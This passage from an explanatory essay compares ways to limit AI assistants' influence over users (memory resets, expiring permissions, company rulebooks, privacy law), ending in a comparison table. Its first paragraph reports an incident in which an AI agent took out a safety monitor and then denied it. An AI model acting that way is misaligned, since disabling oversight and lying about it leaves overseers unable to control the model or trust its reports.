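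Written rules don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed an incident a week earlier, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and, when the matter came up, denied it. That incident also casts doubt on the memory rule that requires models to explain accurately how they used personal context. Users who ask for an explanation would still need another way to check it.

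Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It plays a crucial role in training, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Outsiders can test a specific rule more easily than character, for instance by changing a payee's bank details and seeing whether the agent asks about the change. Good character may help more in situations that no rule covers.

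Companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like, but they have to follow privacy laws. The rights to accuracy and correction in the GDPR and CCPA cover data rather than influence. The saver could use them to correct a note about the car, but not to find out that they had stopped checking the advice.

### Which routes remain open

Habit is the hardest of the four routes to limit because it depends more on the user than on what the software stores. Authority is the easiest because a program outside the model can enforce a maximum amount and an expiry date. The table assumes that each limit is used alone.

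| Limit | Habit | Knowledge of the user | Distorted memory | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reset of notes | Open | Closed until new notes build up | Closed until new notes build up | Open, because permissions survive |
| Ceiling on reliance | Partly closed for groups; hard to enforce for one person | Open | Open | Open |
| Expiring permissions | Open | Open | Open for advice; restricts the resulting actions | Partly closed; open within the limits until expiry |
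| Notes the user can correct and delete | Open | Partly closed, if the user deletes notes and their copies | Partly closed, for errors the user notices | Open |
| DeChant's four principles | Open | Partly closed, if the user deletes memories | Partly closed; errors in the original record remain | Open |
| PLACE | Open | Partly closed, for memories outside the question's scope | Partly closed; current, relevant false beliefs get through | Open |
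| Moving memories to another company | Open | Open, and two companies may have the data | Open, unless the user corrects the summary | Partly closed; the new agent needs fresh permissions, but the old ones remain |
| Companies' rules for their models | Partly closed, if models follow them | Partly closed, if models follow them | Partly closed, if models follow them | Partly closed, if models follow them |
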